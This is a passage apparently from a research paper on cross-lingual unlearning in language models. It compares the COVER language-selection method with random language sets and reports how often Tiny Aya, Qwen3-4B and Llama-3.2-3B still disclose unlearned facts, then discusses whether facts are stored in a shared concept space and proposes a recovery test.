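Even with COVER, between 27% and 45% of access remained in the languages left out. The gains were also smaller on real news articles with human translations. COVER lowered residual access by 6.1% in Tiny Aya and 2.6% in Qwen when prompts began at the start of an article, and by less for passages from the middle. Tiny Aya also generated less accurate text for the articles it was meant to retain.

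When the models wrote their own answers, about a quarter of the answers still gave the unlearned fact in full. The table compares COVER with three randomly chosen sets of languages, using a group of six languages with different scripts.

| Model | Fact given in full, random sets | Fact given in full, COVER | Any disclosure, random sets | Any disclosure, COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 29% | 26% | 52% | 47% |
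| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 25% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29% | 26% | 52% | 50% |

These averages cover all six languages, including the three in which the models had unlearned the facts. Many of the leaks may have come from those three, judging by a related experiment with Qwen. In that experiment, the fact came out in full in 39% of answers in the languages left out of unlearning and 34% of answers across all six. If both figures count the same kind of leak, the rate in the unlearned languages was about 30%.

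A model can lose 95% of its access to a fact, as measured by likelihood, and still often state it in the language used for unlearning. *μ²-Bench* found a similar gap between likelihood and written answers. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, which the leakage rate of a retain-only model would reveal. If they are not guesses, a stricter stopping rule might prevent more leaks than a better choice of languages, though it would probably do more damage to other facts.

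### What the results imply about a shared concept space

The twofold difference between the best and worst sets of languages is evidence against every language relying on the same stored fact and reaching it in the same way. If they did, unlearning in any language would work about equally well everywhere. But COVER's gains also suggest that unlearning a fact in one language tends to remove it in others with similar internal representations. This favours partial sharing, although COVER averages over all layers and so can't show that the sharing happens in the middle ones. Its gains may also partly reflect a common script or vocabulary, so it would be useful to compare COVER with choosing languages by script alone.

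MUTE provides better evidence about the middle layers, since changing one of them affected questions in languages absent from the forget set. But this could happen even if the model stored the chemistry separately for each language, as long as questions in every language produced similar states at that layer. Disrupting those states would block access to all the copies without erasing any. Lizzo and Heck's removal of the shared subspace comes closer to testing storage itself, but their result has the same weakness if the model uses the shared directions to look up facts.

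A recovery test across languages could help show whether unlearning erases facts or only makes them inaccessible. After unlearning, researchers could briefly retrain the model on half of the forgotten facts in Hindi, then test it on the other half in English. If it could now answer correctly, it must still have stored those facts, and the unlearning had only blocked a way of retrieving them that the two languages share.
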